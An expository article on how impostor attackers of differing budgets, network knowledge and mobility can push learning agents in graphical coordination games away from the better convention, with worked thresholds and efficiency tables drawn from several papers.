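# Adversarial robustness of multi-agent learning: deliberate and random perturbations compared

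## How agents learn from their neighbours, and how that learning can be disturbed

Multi-agent learning is the study of groups whose members, called agents, adjust their behaviour in response to one another. Agents may be robots, sensors, computer programs or people. In many such groups nobody is in charge. Each agent sees a few neighbours and follows a simple rule, and the group's behaviour results from many small adjustments. Engineers use this design for drone fleets, wind farms and sensor networks, partly because it needs little communication. However, an agent that learns from its neighbours also learns from any that are faulty or impostors.

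Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a group of agents still does well when someone deliberately interferes. Deliberate interference is usually compared with accidents, such as dropped radio messages and drifting sensors. Designers want to know whether a system that copes with accidents will also cope with attacks. Both are perturbations, meaning outside changes to an agent's payoffs, observations, messages or actions.

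### Two channels and a learning rule

Take a team of drones that has to settle on one of two radio channels, x and y. Channel x is clearer. Two drones can talk only if they are on the same channel, and no ground station assigns one, so each drone watches the neighbours within range and now and then decides whether to switch. This is a graphical coordination game: a game on a network in which each agent picks one of two conventions and earns something for every neighbour that matches it. For each link, a drone earns:

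| | Neighbour on x | Neighbour on y |
|---|---|---|
| Drone on x | 1 + α | 0 |
| Drone on y | 0 | 1 |

The payoff gain, α, is how much more an agent gets from matching a neighbour on x than on y. An agent's total payoff, Uᵢ, is the sum of its payoffs from each neighbour. If α = 0.5, a drone with one neighbour on x and two on y would get 1.5 on x and 2 on y, so it does best to stay on y, the worse channel. If the whole team is on one channel, a drone that switches alone gets zero. All-x and all-y are therefore both Nash equilibria, states in which no agent gains by changing its own action while the others keep theirs.

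*Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) uses this game to study impostors. In economics, *The Dynamics of Social Innovation* (Young, 2010) uses the same payoffs to model a society that does business by handshake and might move to written contracts.

The learning rule in both works is log-linear learning, which the economist Lawrence Blume proposed in 1993. At each step chance picks one agent to revise its choice, and all the others repeat theirs. The agent works out what each convention would pay against its neighbours' present actions, and then picks x with probability

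exp(βUᵢ(x)) / [exp(βUᵢ(x)) + exp(βUᵢ(y))]

and y otherwise. The parameter β sets how closely the agent follows its payoffs. At β = 0 it tosses a coin, and as β grows it nearly always makes the best reply. Cheap mistakes are more common than expensive ones. A drone whose two neighbours are both on y, and which would lose 2 by leaving, picks x about 12% of the time at β = 1, 1.8% of the time at β = 2 and 0.005% of the time at β = 5.

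### Why the team ends up on the better channel

The long-run behaviour of this rule is easy to work out because the game has a potential function. That is a single number Φ for the state of the whole group, with the property that whenever one agent changes its action alone, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's own payoff. With no attacker about, Φ is half the sum of everyone's payoffs: each link on which both ends play x adds 1 + α, each link on which both play y adds 1, and a mismatched link adds nothing. (The half is there because every link pays two agents.)

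Games with such a function are potential games, and log-linear learning has a known long-run distribution in all of them. As Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, set out, the share of time the group spends in a state is proportional to exp(βΦ) for that state. Three drones in a ring, each within range of the other two, have eight possible states of four kinds. With α = 0.5 the formula gives:

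| State | Φ | Total payoff, as a share of the best | Share of time, β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on x | 4.5 | 100% | 12.5% | 68.3% | 94.3% |
| Two on x, one on y (3 states) | 1.5 | 33% | 37.5% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| One on x, two on y (3 states) | 1 | 22% | 37.5% | 6.2% | 0.3% |
| All on y | 3 | 67% | 12.5% | 15.3% | 4.7% |

At β = 5 the team spends more than 99.9% of its time on x. All-x is the stochastically stable state, which means it keeps a positive share of the time as mistakes become vanishingly rare. The share for all-y falls to zero, even though all-y is an equilibrium.

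The argument also applies to networks other than the ring. A link can add at most 1 + α to the potential, and all-x is the only state in which every link adds that much, so all-x has the highest potential on every connected network for every positive α. The ratio of time on all-x to time on all-y is exp(αβ|E|), where |E| is the number of links. If β is high enough, even a tiny advantage for x makes the agents spend far more time on all-x than on all-y.

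The result depends on the payoffs for a mismatch. Suppose y paid 3 whatever the neighbour did, while x paid 4 for a match and 0 otherwise. Everyone would be better off on x, but the potential would be higher at y, because a drone alone on x loses 3 and a drone alone on y loses only 1. Log-linear learning would then settle on y. Young notes that in such games α has to be the gain in potential rather than the gain in pay. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* reports theoretical work in which agents that imitate successful neighbours can instead favour the better-paying option over the safer one. In the drones' game, a mismatch pays zero to both sides, so the better-paying option is also the safer one.

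### Mistakes as a way out

A rule with mistakes in it does better than a rule without them because mistakes let the team leave an option it has agreed on. With perfect best replies, the team would stay forever on whichever option it first agreed on, even if that was y. With mistakes, it can leave either option, and it leaves y more easily than x.

For the three-drone ring to leave all-y, one drone must mistakenly switch to x, which lowers its payoff by 2. The next drone to revise then sees one neighbour on each channel and prefers x, which pays 1.5 rather than 1, and the third follows. To leave all-x, the first drone must lose 3 by switching to y, and the second must then make another mistake, losing 0.5, before y becomes the best reply for the third. The total loss is therefore 2 for leaving all-y and 3.5 for leaving all-x, and for large β the odds of these escapes shrink roughly as exp(−2β)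 and exp(−3.5β), respectively. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) makes the same comparison for agents that dislike risk. Comparing these losses is also the method that still works once an attacker has destroyed the potential function.

Stochastic stability describes behaviour in the very long run, which can take impractically long to reach. Starting from all-y, the average number of revisions before any of the three drones first tries x is about 8 at β = 1, 56 at β = 2, and 22,000 at β = 5. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) finds that in certain potential games the settling time grows exponentially with the rationality level. Young concludes that only intermediate values of β are useful, because the group never stays coordinated if β is too low and nobody experiments if it is too high.

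A population can switch from y to x surprisingly quickly. Young simulated rings and square grids in which every agent has four neighbours, with α and β both equal to 1. A period is the time in which each agent is expected to revise its choice once. A lone agent surrounded by y-players would take about 54 periods to try x, but 99% of the population was playing x in under 25. Once one agent chose x by mistake, its neighbours had more reason to choose it too. The network's shape strongly affects this speed, but not which convention wins in the end. With α = 2/3, x took over within 25 periods on a network of tight groups of four, whatever its size. On a branching tree with the same number of links per agent, the wait grew without limit as the network grew.

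The kind of mistake agents make also matters. In an older model, agents err with a small fixed probability and then choose at random, so a ruinous mistake is as likely as a trivial one. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Truncated Noisy Best-Response Algorithms*, instead rule out bad mistakes by having each agent pick at random only among actions within some margin m of its best reply. They study two-player games of a different type, in which coverage or task assignment earns a score between 0 and 1 and the worst equilibrium can score as little as half. In the long run, their agents keep returning to some state that scores above 1/2 + m and never visit one that scores below 1/2 − 3m/2. Log-linear learning has no such lower limit because it favours the best state by making every state possible, so the drones will, very rarely, return to y even when nobody interferes.

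The designer builds all of this noise into the learning rule, but noise from outside can have much the same effect. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) models radio links that each flip a message with probability p, independently at each update. If the agents average over the flips, the group behaves exactly as it would on perfect links with β reduced to β(1 − 2p). With a fifth of messages flipped, for example, β = 2 acts like β = 1.2. In simulations of 100 agents, repeating each message five to ten times recovered most of the benefit of full averaging. Agents that act on each garbled reading as it arrives do worse, and raising β does not eliminate the problem.

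The two conventions in that model are equally good. If x has the higher payoff, as it does for the drones, the same calculation gives a small extra push towards x of αp per neighbour, because a false report of x raises the apparent payoff of x by 1 + α, while a false report of y raises that of y by only 1. Random noise of this kind weakens the team's coordination but doesn't tend to drive the team to y.

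### Averaging and reward

Many groups of agents have no payoffs but must agree on a number. In consensus by averaging, each agent repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values. For example, three drones in a line start at 100, 110 and 120 metres, and each takes the plain average of its own height and its neighbours'. After one round they are at 105, 110 and 115 metres, after two at 107.5, 110 and 112.5, and they converge on 110. Small errors that cancel out make the heights jitter, but a single drone that never updates does far more harm. If the last drone reports 150 at every step, the other two climb towards 150, as would every other drone in a longer line. The effect is the same whether the drone's altimeter has jammed or somebody has hijacked it. The standard remedy is a trimming filter, which discards the most extreme reports before averaging.

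In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, the agents start without a payoff table. Each one observes part of its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward that the whole team usually shares. Over many trials it adjusts its policy, the mapping from what it observes to what it does. Its teammates are learning too, so the problem it faces keeps changing. In independent Q-learning, for instance, each agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward every action brings and treats the other agents as part of the environment. According to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025), this method converges only in very restricted cases. A designer therefore rarely has anything like the potential function to predict where the team will settle, and has to find out by experiment. Teams also commonly stop learning once they are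 in use, so a policy that came to rely on a teammate's messages in training keeps relying on them after someone has tampered with that teammate.

### Three choices behind every disturbance

A disturbance's budget is the number of agents it can reach at one time, k out of n, or the fraction γ = k/n. Disturbances with the same budget can still differ in which agents they hit, whether they stay with those agents, and what they do to them. Any of these three can be left to chance, and authors use the word "random" for each.

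| | Left to chance | Chosen by an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents | Drones drawn by lot | Drones picked with a map of the network |
| Whether the targets change | A fresh draw at every step | The same targets for good, or new ones as the team's actions change |
| What happens to them | Static that flips x and y alike | A fake neighbour that always plays y |

The combinations occur in ordinary situations. When a few drones leave the factory with bad radios, chance determines once which drones are faulty, and those drones stay faulty. When a jammer sweeps the sky blindly but always imitates channel y, it hits drones at random, but its effect on them is deliberate.

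Two attackers with the same budget and the same targets can differ greatly in strength. In the model of Brown and colleagues, the attacker poses as one extra neighbour playing y, which adds 1 to the target's payoff for choosing y. The target can still choose x. With α = 0.5 and two real neighbours on x, it earns 3 on x and 1 on y. Paarporn, Alizadeh and Marden (2019), in *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games*, compare this kind of influence with an attack that forces an agent to play one convention permanently, which they liken to surrounding the agent with an unlimited number of impostors.

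Attackers can also differ in aim. In the three-drone table, a team whose drones all choose y still earns 67% of the best total, while a split team earns 33% or 22%. An attacker that wants to do damage may therefore prefer to push some agents towards x and others towards y. Paarporn, Canty and colleagues (2019) study this kind of attacker in *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games*. They also treat knowledge of the network and the ability to change targets as separate advantages, which gives four types of attacker instead of the two in a simple comparison of random and adversarial.

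Small enough disturbances do little to disrupt learning. Maddux and colleagues show that log-linear learning still gets close to the best state when every observed payoff is off by a small amount. Their proof requires only that the errors stay within a bound, whether or not they are random. The theorem covers games with at least four actions per player, and the permitted error shrinks very fast as players are added, so it offers little assurance for large teams. *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in games with a continuous range of actions, an equilibrium that survives every sufficiently small change to the players' incentives also attracts nearby learners, with high probability, when their feedback is randomly noisy. In that setting, protection against the worst case also protects against chance. The disturbance from an impostor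 that adds a full unit of payoff is far too large to count as small.

With larger disturbances, the three choices have to be kept separate, and the best-known comparison in the coordination game does not fully separate them. Brown and colleagues define a random attacker, which draws k new targets at every step; a fixed attacker, which uses knowledge of the network to choose its targets once; and a moving attacker, which picks new targets as the agents' actions change. All three push y in the same way. Comparing the fixed and moving attackers isolates the effect of changing targets, since both know the network. The random and fixed attackers differ both in whether they use the network to choose targets and in whether they change them, so comparing those two cannot separate the effects.

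Every position on the three-drone ring is alike, so an attacker that can reach only one drone gains nothing from choosing its target carefully. The two attackers therefore differ only in whether the target changes. Brown and colleagues computed the long-run behaviour for α = 0.375. As β rose, the attacker that redrew its target at random at every step held a growing share of the drones on y, while the share held by the fixed attacker shrank. On this small ring, the random attacker is more dangerous because it keeps changing its target.

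## Random, fixed and moving attackers in a coordination game

The three-drone ring is too small to show how much an attacker's budget matters, or whether a map of the network helps the attacker. Brown and colleagues answered both questions for rings of any size, and partly for other networks. Their work extends a conference paper by Borowski and Marden, *Understanding the influence of adversaries in distributed systems* (2015), on when influence over a few agents can spread until it overturns the better convention.

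In the model, the attacker wants every agent to play y, as an advertiser might want every customer to buy a rival product. It attaches one impostor that plays y to each of k agents, which adds 1 to each target's payoff for y. Nobody tries to detect the impostors.

The three attackers need different amounts of information. The random attacker, which redraws its k targets at every step, needs only the number of agents. The fixed attacker needs the structure of the network, and the moving attacker needs both that structure and every agent's current action.

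Brown and colleagues measure an attacker's strength by its susceptibility threshold. The attacker can make all-y the only stochastically stable state when the payoff gain α is below this threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it can do so even when the payoff for matching on x is almost 50% higher than the payoff for matching on y.

### Targets that stay the same

An impostor that never moves leaves the potential function Φ intact, except that it adds 1 when its target plays y. A ring of n agents has n links, so with k such impostors the potential is (1 + α)n if everyone plays x and n + k if everyone plays y. All-y has the higher potential when αn < k, so the threshold for α is at most k/n. Three impostors on a ring of ten can win only if α is below 0.3.

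The attacker also has to prevent a split. Suppose everyone is on y, and then a run of m neighbouring agents, s of them targets, switches to x. The run's m − 1 inner links each yield α more than before, the two links at its ends now yield nothing, and the s impostors stop contributing, so the potential changes by α(m − 1) − 2 − s. All-y survives only if this change is negative for every run, that is, if α < (2 + s)/(m − 1). The attack is most vulnerable to a long run with few targets, so the attacker should space its targets evenly. Brown and colleagues prove that even spacing always achieves the full k/n.

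In a ring of 20 agents with ten impostors, the threshold is 0.5 if every other agent has an impostor. If all ten impostors sit side by side, they leave ten agents in a row untouched, and the threshold falls to 2/9, or about 0.22. But the threshold measures only whether the attacker can win over the whole team. The side-by-side impostors can keep their own ten targets on y until α reaches 8/11, about 0.73, while evenly spaced impostors lose every agent well before that.

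### The cost of leaving a convention

When the targets keep changing, the game no longer has a potential function, so Brown and colleagues use resistance trees, a method that Young developed for studying conventions. It generalises the comparison of losses in the three-drone example. The resistance of a switch is the payoff that the switching agent gives up, or zero if it gives up nothing. The resistance of a route between two states is the sum of the resistances of its switches.

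The method uses only resting points, the states (or closed groups of states) that agents leave only if someone makes a mistake. For each resting point, it finds the set of routes from all the others with the lowest total resistance, a measure of how unlikely the required mistakes are. These routes form a tree, and the resting point whose tree has the lowest total resistance is stochastically stable. If all-x and all-y are the only resting points, the team ends up on whichever is harder to leave.

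With no attacker, agents on a ring must lose a total payoff of 2 + nα to leave all-x. The first agent to switch loses 2 + 2α, each of the next n − 2 loses α, and the last loses nothing because both its neighbours already play y. Leaving all-y requires a loss of only 2, because after the first switch every neighbour gains by following.

With a random attacker, an agent has an impostor with probability k/n at each revision. For large β, the case in which switching is easier determines how easily the agent switches, however rarely that case occurs. An agent on x therefore switches to y as easily as if it always had an impostor, and an agent on y switches to x as easily as if it never had one. Brown and colleagues describe random attackers as "all offense and no defense".

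The first agent to leave all-x now gives up 2(1 + α) − 1 = 1 + 2α. After that, an agent with one neighbour on each channel gets 1 + α on x but 2 on y when it has an impostor, so if α < 1 the rest of the ring can follow without giving anything up. The first agent to leave all-y still gives up 2. The random attacker therefore wins if 1 + 2α < 2, which gives a threshold of 1/2. One sentence of the published proof swaps these two losses, but the inequalities after it use them correctly. The threshold is the same for any budget k from 1 to n − 1, and rises to 1 only at k = n, when every agent always has an impostor.

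This explains why a weak random attacker is more effective than a weak fixed one. With ten agents, α = 0.4 and no attacker, the resistance to leaving all-x is 6. A single fixed impostor lowers the resistance to the first switch by 1 but doesn't help y spread. The resistance to leaving all-x is then 5, against 2 for leaving all-y, so the team stays on x. A single impostor that moves at random will eventually be next to whichever agent has to switch next. This lowers the resistance to leaving all-x to 1.8, and the team ends up on y.

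With a large budget, the fixed attacker does better because its impostors also keep agents on y. A target with one neighbour on each channel loses 1 − α by going back to x. With six impostors and α = 0.55, leaving all-y requires a payoff loss of 4.25 under the fixed attacker and leaving all-x requires a loss of 3.75, so y wins. Under the random attacker, the losses are 2 for leaving all-y and 2.1 for leaving all-x, so x wins.

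### An attacker that reacts

The moving attacker can use one impostor to attack, by attaching it to an agent that still plays x next to a neighbour playing y. It can use others to guard, by attaching them to the two agents playing y that border the longest run of x. Leaving all-x always requires a payoff loss of 1 + 2α, as with the random attacker, so the threshold depends on how well the attacker can guard all-y.

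A single impostor can't block both ends of a run of x, so x can always spread from the other end. The resistance to leaving all-y is 2, and the threshold is 1/2, which is no better for the attacker than with an impostor that moves at random.

With two impostors, the attacker can guard both neighbours of the first agent to try x. The second switch then adds 1 − α, which brings the total resistance to 3 − α and the threshold to 2/3. Once two agents are on x, the attacker needs one of its impostors to attack again, and x spreads without adding resistance. The attacker could instead keep both impostors on guard, but then nothing pushes the run of x back, and the team can settle partly on x and partly on y. Brown and colleagues show that this doesn't help the attacker, because at α = 2/3, m such mixed resting points add at most m(1 − α) to the resistance of the minimum-resistance tree leading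 to all-x and at least that much to that of the one leading to all-y.

Three impostors are enough to guard both ends and attack as well. After the first switch to x, each of the next n − 2 costs 1 − α, so leaving all-y costs 2 + (n − 2)(1 − α). This is more than 1 + 2α whenever α < (n − 1)/n. The paper argues that no larger budget below n does better because moving attackers are more capable than fixed ones, but this gives an inequality in the wrong direction. The limit is still correct, because with fewer than n impostors some agent in all-y always has none, so the team can leave at a cost of at most 2 + (n − 2)(1 − α).

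| Attacker on a ring (k < n, α < 1) | Cost of leaving all-x | Cost of leaving all-y | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + nα | 2 | none |
| Fixed | 1 + (n − k + 1)α | 2 + (k − 1)(1 − α) | k/n |
| Random, redrawn at every step | 1 + 2α | 2 | 1/2 |
| Moving, k = 1 | 1 + 2α | 2 | 1/2 |
| Moving, k = 2 | 1 + 2α | 3 − α | 2/3 |
| Moving, k ≥ 3 | 1 + 2α | 2 + (n − 2)(1 − α) | (n − 1)/n |

For a ring of ten agents, the thresholds are:

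| Attacker | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Random, redrawn at every step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moving | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The random attacker beats the fixed one as long as k is below half the team, and loses to it above that.

### Other networks

For a fixed attacker on any network, comparing all-x with all-y again gives an upper limit of k/|E| on the threshold, where |E| is the number of links. Extra links make a team harder to convert, because each link on x adds α to the potential of all-x, while each impostor adds only 1 to the potential of all-y. A defender who can choose the network can therefore add links to make the team more robust. Linking ten agents all to one another, for example, gives 45 links instead of the ring's ten and lowers the limit for one impostor from 0.1 to about 0.02.

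The limit k/|E| is not always achievable, because the team may split. Brown and colleagues give an exact condition for any given set of targets, but checking it requires going through every subset of agents, about a thousand for ten agents and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. The check must be repeated for each set of targets.

Against a random attacker, each network has a single threshold for every budget k from 1 to n − 1. The budget affects how often an agent has an impostor, but not how much payoff the agent loses by switching, with or without one. Brown and colleagues give the threshold's value only for rings. For ten agents all linked to one another, adding up the payoff losses in the same way gives 1/9. A fixed attacker would need five impostors to match that.

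### How long it takes

All these thresholds describe the limit in which β is very large and the team has unlimited time. For ordinary values of β, the three-drone ring with one impostor is a useful check. The thresholds there are 1/3 for the fixed attacker and 1/2 for the random one, which is why only the random attacker gained ground at α = 0.375 as β rose. Solving the model at four values of β gives these average shares of agents on y:

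| α = 0.375 | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed impostor | 47% | 35% | 22% | 8% |
| Impostor redrawn at every step | 48% | 55% | 76% | 97% |

At α = 0.25 both attackers should win, and both do: at β = 10 the shares are 92% and 98%.

The two attackers differ greatly only when the agents hardly ever make mistakes, and play then changes very slowly. If the team starts on all-x and faces the random attacker, the first agent tries y after an average of about 19,000 revisions at β = 5 and about 120 million at β = 10. At β = 1, where the team moves quickly, the two attackers do almost equally well.

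The thresholds are also less sharp than they look. Under a fixed attacker, the ratio of the team's time on all-y to its time on all-x is exp(β(k − αn)). With ten agents, three impostors, β = 5 and α = 0.28, just under the threshold, the team spends only 2.7 times as long on all-y as on all-x.

Brown and colleagues also simulated how long each attacker takes to first bring a ring of ten agents from all-x to all-y, with β = 2 and α from 0.2 to 0.6. The moving attacker was at least ten times as fast as the other two when k was small and α large. Its largest gain came from adding a third impostor, as the thresholds would suggest. With one impostor and α of 0.4 or more, the fixed attacker took at least twice as long as the random one. In the other cases, the fixed and random attackers' times were hard to distinguish.

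The payoff gain had a much larger effect. A single random impostor took nearly 100 times as long at α = 0.6 as at α = 0.4. As k approached n, all three attackers needed about the same time, which doesn't fit the thresholds. With nine impostors and α = 0.6, by the thresholds, the random attacker should lose in the long run and the other two should win, yet all three reached all-y about equally fast.

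The budget stops mattering only when β is large. With nine impostors among ten agents, a random attacker leaves any given agent unguarded one time in ten. Most departures from all-y happen at those times only if exp(β) is greater than 9, that is, if β is above about 2.2. With one impostor, most departures from all-x happen with the impostor's help only if β is above the same value.

For one impostor among 100 agents, the figure is 4.6. At that β and α = 0.4, it takes about 195,000 revisions on average, nearly 2,000 per agent, before any agent tries y. So one random impostor has the same threshold as n − 1 of them, but this matters little in practice in a large team.

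Jaleel and Shamma (2018) point to the same gap between long-run and short-run behaviour in *Path to Stochastic Stability*. They note that stochastic stability can't distinguish learning rules that reach the same stable states. In a sensor-coverage example, they find that log-linear learning and Metropolis learning, which have the same stable states, take distinctly different paths to them.

Maddux and colleagues prove an upper bound on the time log-linear learning needs to get close to the state with the highest potential. The bound grows exponentially with the number of agents, which they show is unavoidable in general because finding that state is computationally hard. If the agents are interchangeable, the bound grows only polynomially. It requires a potential function, so it can't cover the random or the moving attacker.

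Resistance trees require that the chance of each switch depend only on the present state. Collins, Xu and Brown (2022) point out in *A Coupling Approach to Analyzing Games with Dynamic Environments* that it is unclear how to use the trees when payoffs depend on the history of play, as they would if an attacker chose targets based on their past behaviour.

They instead compare such a game with a simpler one whose payoffs never change. If x is always at least as attractive as in the simpler game, and y is never more attractive, then all-x is stable whenever it is stable in the simpler game. The game with impostors can be compared with a ring on which every agent permanently has one impostor, where all-x is stable if α > 1. So when α > 1, a ring is safe in the long run from any attacker that adds at most one impostor per agent, however the attacker chooses its targets.

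### Chance or movement?

The random attacker both chooses its targets at random and changes them over time. An attacker that chooses k targets at random once and then keeps them separates these two factors.

This attacker is a fixed attacker with arbitrary placement, so the condition on runs applies to it. Its threshold is the lower of k/n and the smallest value of (2 + s)/(m − 1) over all runs. On a ring of up to ten agents, the second value is never below k/n, even if all the targets are adjacent, so every draw gives a threshold of exactly k/n, the same as the best placement a fixed attacker could choose. On the ten-agent ring, the thresholds are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for one, three and six impostors, with or without a map.

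On that ring, the random attacker therefore does better at small budgets and worse at large ones only because it moves, and random selection itself makes no difference.

On larger rings, choosing targets at random starts to weaken the attack. With eleven agents and five impostors, one draw in 42 puts all the targets side by side, which lowers the threshold from 0.45 to 0.4. With 1,000 agents and 500 impostors, chance typically leaves some run of about nine agents with no impostor, which limits the threshold to about 0.25, compared with 0.5 for even spacing. If α is slightly above that limit, small groups of agents keep playing x while the rest of the ring stays on y.

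When a network has clusters, the random placement of impostors matters even in small teams. In two triangles joined by one link, three impostors usually have a threshold of 3/7, but one draw in ten puts all three in the same triangle, which lowers the threshold to 1/3. Paarporn and colleagues study an attacker that has no map and can't move, but they assume the placement that harms the team least, so their figures for this attacker don't describe a typical draw.

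Impostors placed at random and kept in place act like permanent random differences between the agents. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) studies such differences on random networks where each agent has four neighbours and its own threshold for adopting a convention. When the thresholds vary only a little, the stable state changes from widespread adoption to very little adoption as their average rises above 0.5. With so little variation, the average determines the outcome, much as the number of impostors does on a small ring.

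Very little movement is enough to change the long-run result. Suppose the attacker redraws its targets with some small fixed probability at each step. In the limit of large β, waiting for the next redraw adds no resistance, so the resistance to leaving all-x is again 1 + 2α and the resistance to leaving all-y is 2. The threshold is 1/2 even if the attacker redraws once in a million steps on average, and k/n if it never does. This jump is a reason for caution in using the threshold as a practical guide, because at ordinary values of β an attacker that rarely moves would behave for most purposes like one that stays put.

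Movement also matters only if the agents react to their current payoffs. If each agent instead averaged its payoffs over many redraws, it would see a steady bonus of k/n for playing y. The game would again have a potential function, with value n + k for all-y and (1 + α)n for all-x, and the threshold would return to k/n. For a ten-agent team facing one random impostor, averaging would lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. With six impostors, it would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, because agents would no longer have the moments without a bonus for y that let the team escape from y.

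This distinction affects how to read a later paper, *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games* (Collins and Brown, 2020), which uses the same impostors and adds a small cost p to each agent for playing y. Collins and Brown calculate that converting a connected group of n agents with m links takes mα + np impostors, rounded up. They assume that each group always agrees on one convention, and justify this in a footnote by imagining an attacker that keeps redrawing its targets within the group.

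However, for a ring of ten with α = 0.4 and a negligible p, their formula requires four impostors, while Brown and colleagues proved that one is enough if it is redrawn at every step. The formula suits fixed targets, or agents that average. Collins and Brown leave the detailed analysis of redrawn targets to future work.

On a ring, an attacker that does not know the network does best by keeping some of its targets permanently and redrawing the rest. In a proof by Paarporn and colleagues, the permanent impostors hold their targets on y, and the roaming ones help y to spread. With t permanent impostors and at least one roaming, leaving all-y requires a total payoff loss of 2 + (t − 1)(1 − α) and leaving all-x requires 1 + 2α, so the threshold is t/(t + 1). On a ring of ten, an attacker with three impostors reaches 0.67 if it keeps two of them in place, compared with 0.3 if it keeps all three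 and 0.5 if it redraws all three. With six impostors, five of them permanent, it reaches 0.83. The moving attacker, which sees every agent's current action, reaches 0.9 with either three or six impostors.

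## What an attacker gains from knowing the network and from moving

An attacker that only wants to lower the team's total payoff can do more damage by splitting the team than by converting everyone to y, because mismatched links yield no payoff.

Paarporn and colleagues work out how much damage such an attacker can do. The attacker has γn impostors, at most one per agent, and each can play either convention. An impostor playing x adds 1 + α to its target's payoff for x. The attacker tries to minimise efficiency, which is the agents' total payoff divided by the largest total they could reach. If several states are stochastically stable, efficiency is measured at the worst one. The work extends a 2018 conference paper by Canty, Brown, Alizadeh and Marden, *The impact of informed adversarial behavior in graphical coordination games*, adding complete proofs and new results on attackers that move.

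The four types of attacker differ in whether they have a map of the network and whether they are static or can move their impostors as the agents' actions change. An attacker without a map can choose only how many impostors play each convention, not where to place them.

### Why blocks do more harm than conversion

In a large ring with α = 0.5, if everyone plays y, each link gives both its agents a payoff of 1 instead of 1.5, so efficiency is 2/3. If the ring instead repeats a pattern of two agents on x followed by five on y, then out of every seven links, one joins two agents on x, four join two agents on y, and two join an agent on x to an agent on y and give no payoff. Efficiency is then (1.5 + 4)/(7 × 1.5), or about 0.52.

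Shorter blocks would do even more harm, but they don't last. A lone agent on x between two agents on y gets 2 by switching to y and at most 1.5 by staying, even with an impostor on x. A block of L agents that stays on y contributes at most 2L − 1 to the potential function, from L − 1 inner links and up to L impostors. If the block switches to x, it gains L + 1 links worth 1.5 each. The block can last only if 2L − 1 is at least 1.5(L + 1), so L must be at least 5.

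For other values of α, the shortest possible block of y is (2 + α)/(1 − α), rounded up. If L* is that length, the lowest efficiency any of the four attackers can cause on a ring is

(L* + α) / [(1 + α)(L* + 2)].

| α | Efficiency if everyone plays y | Efficiency with the worst blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

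Splitting the team matters most when the two conventions are almost equally good. At α = 0.1, the team loses 44% of its payoff if an attacker splits it, but only 9% if the attacker converts everyone to y.

### The four attackers compared

On a large ring with α = 0.5, the theorems give these efficiencies:

| Attacker | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, no map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
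| Moving, no map | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Static, with map | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Moving, with map | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

A moving attacker that doesn't know the network converts everyone on a large ring to y for any α below 1, however small its budget, by mixing permanent and roaming impostors. More impostors don't help, because the attacker can't form blocks without knowing which agents are next to each other.

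The static attacker with a map needs far more impostors. To hold a long stretch of the ring on y, it has to put impostors on a fraction α of the agents there, plus a few at the ends. With a budget γ below α, it can hold a fraction γ/α of the ring, which lowers efficiency to 1 − γ/(1 + α). Once γ exceeds α, it can hold the whole ring on y and use the remaining impostors to create blocks. To lower efficiency to 0.52, it needs six impostors for every seven agents, with one on each of the five agents playing y and one on either of the two playing x.

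The moving attacker that knows the network reaches the same efficiency with two impostors for every seven agents. It keeps one impostor at each end of every block of y. The end agent there has one neighbour on x and one on y, so with the impostor's influence it loses 1 − α, or 0.5, by switching to x. For a block of five to switch to x, four agents must each take this loss, a total of 2, and the fifth then switches at no loss. If a block does switch, the attacker wins it back with one extra impostor that it can send anywhere on the ring. The first agent to return to y loses 1 + 2α, which is also 2, and the rest follow at no loss. On a ring of 700 agents, the moving attacker needs 201 impostors and the static one needs 600.

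When α is at least 0.5, the blocks of x need no guards. An agent in a block of two loses α by switching to y, and the other agent then follows. An impostor on x can win the block back at a loss of only 1 − α. When α is below 0.5, the moving attacker also needs two guards for each short block of x, but it deploys them only when the block has shrunk to two agents. In that case, the static attacker needs an impostor on every agent in the ring to do maximum damage.

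The figure of 0.52 at α = 0.5 depends on exact ties. With the six static impostors in place, each group of seven agents contributes 12 to the potential whether the ring is all on x, all on y or in blocks. The team would divide its time among these states and many mixtures of them, with an average efficiency of about 0.70. An attacker with an impostor on every agent could avoid the ties by using blocks of two and six, which give an efficiency of 0.54. In a table of simulations in the journal version of the paper, Paarporn and colleagues give 0.542 as the bound for the moving attacker with a map, which is the value for blocks of six rather than five.

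### When a map is worth more than movement

An attacker with only one of the two advantages does more damage with movement if γ is below α, and with a map of the network if γ is above α. At α = 0.5 and a budget of 25%, movement alone lowers efficiency to 0.67, while a map alone lowers it to 0.83. At a budget of 75%, a map alone lowers efficiency to 0.57, while movement alone still lowers it to 0.67.

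With a small budget, a static attacker holds only part of the ring on y and the rest stays on x, while a moving attacker converts the whole ring. When γ = α, the static attacker can also convert the whole ring, so the two are equally effective. Beyond that point, a static attacker that knows the network can split the team, which a moving attacker without that knowledge can't do.

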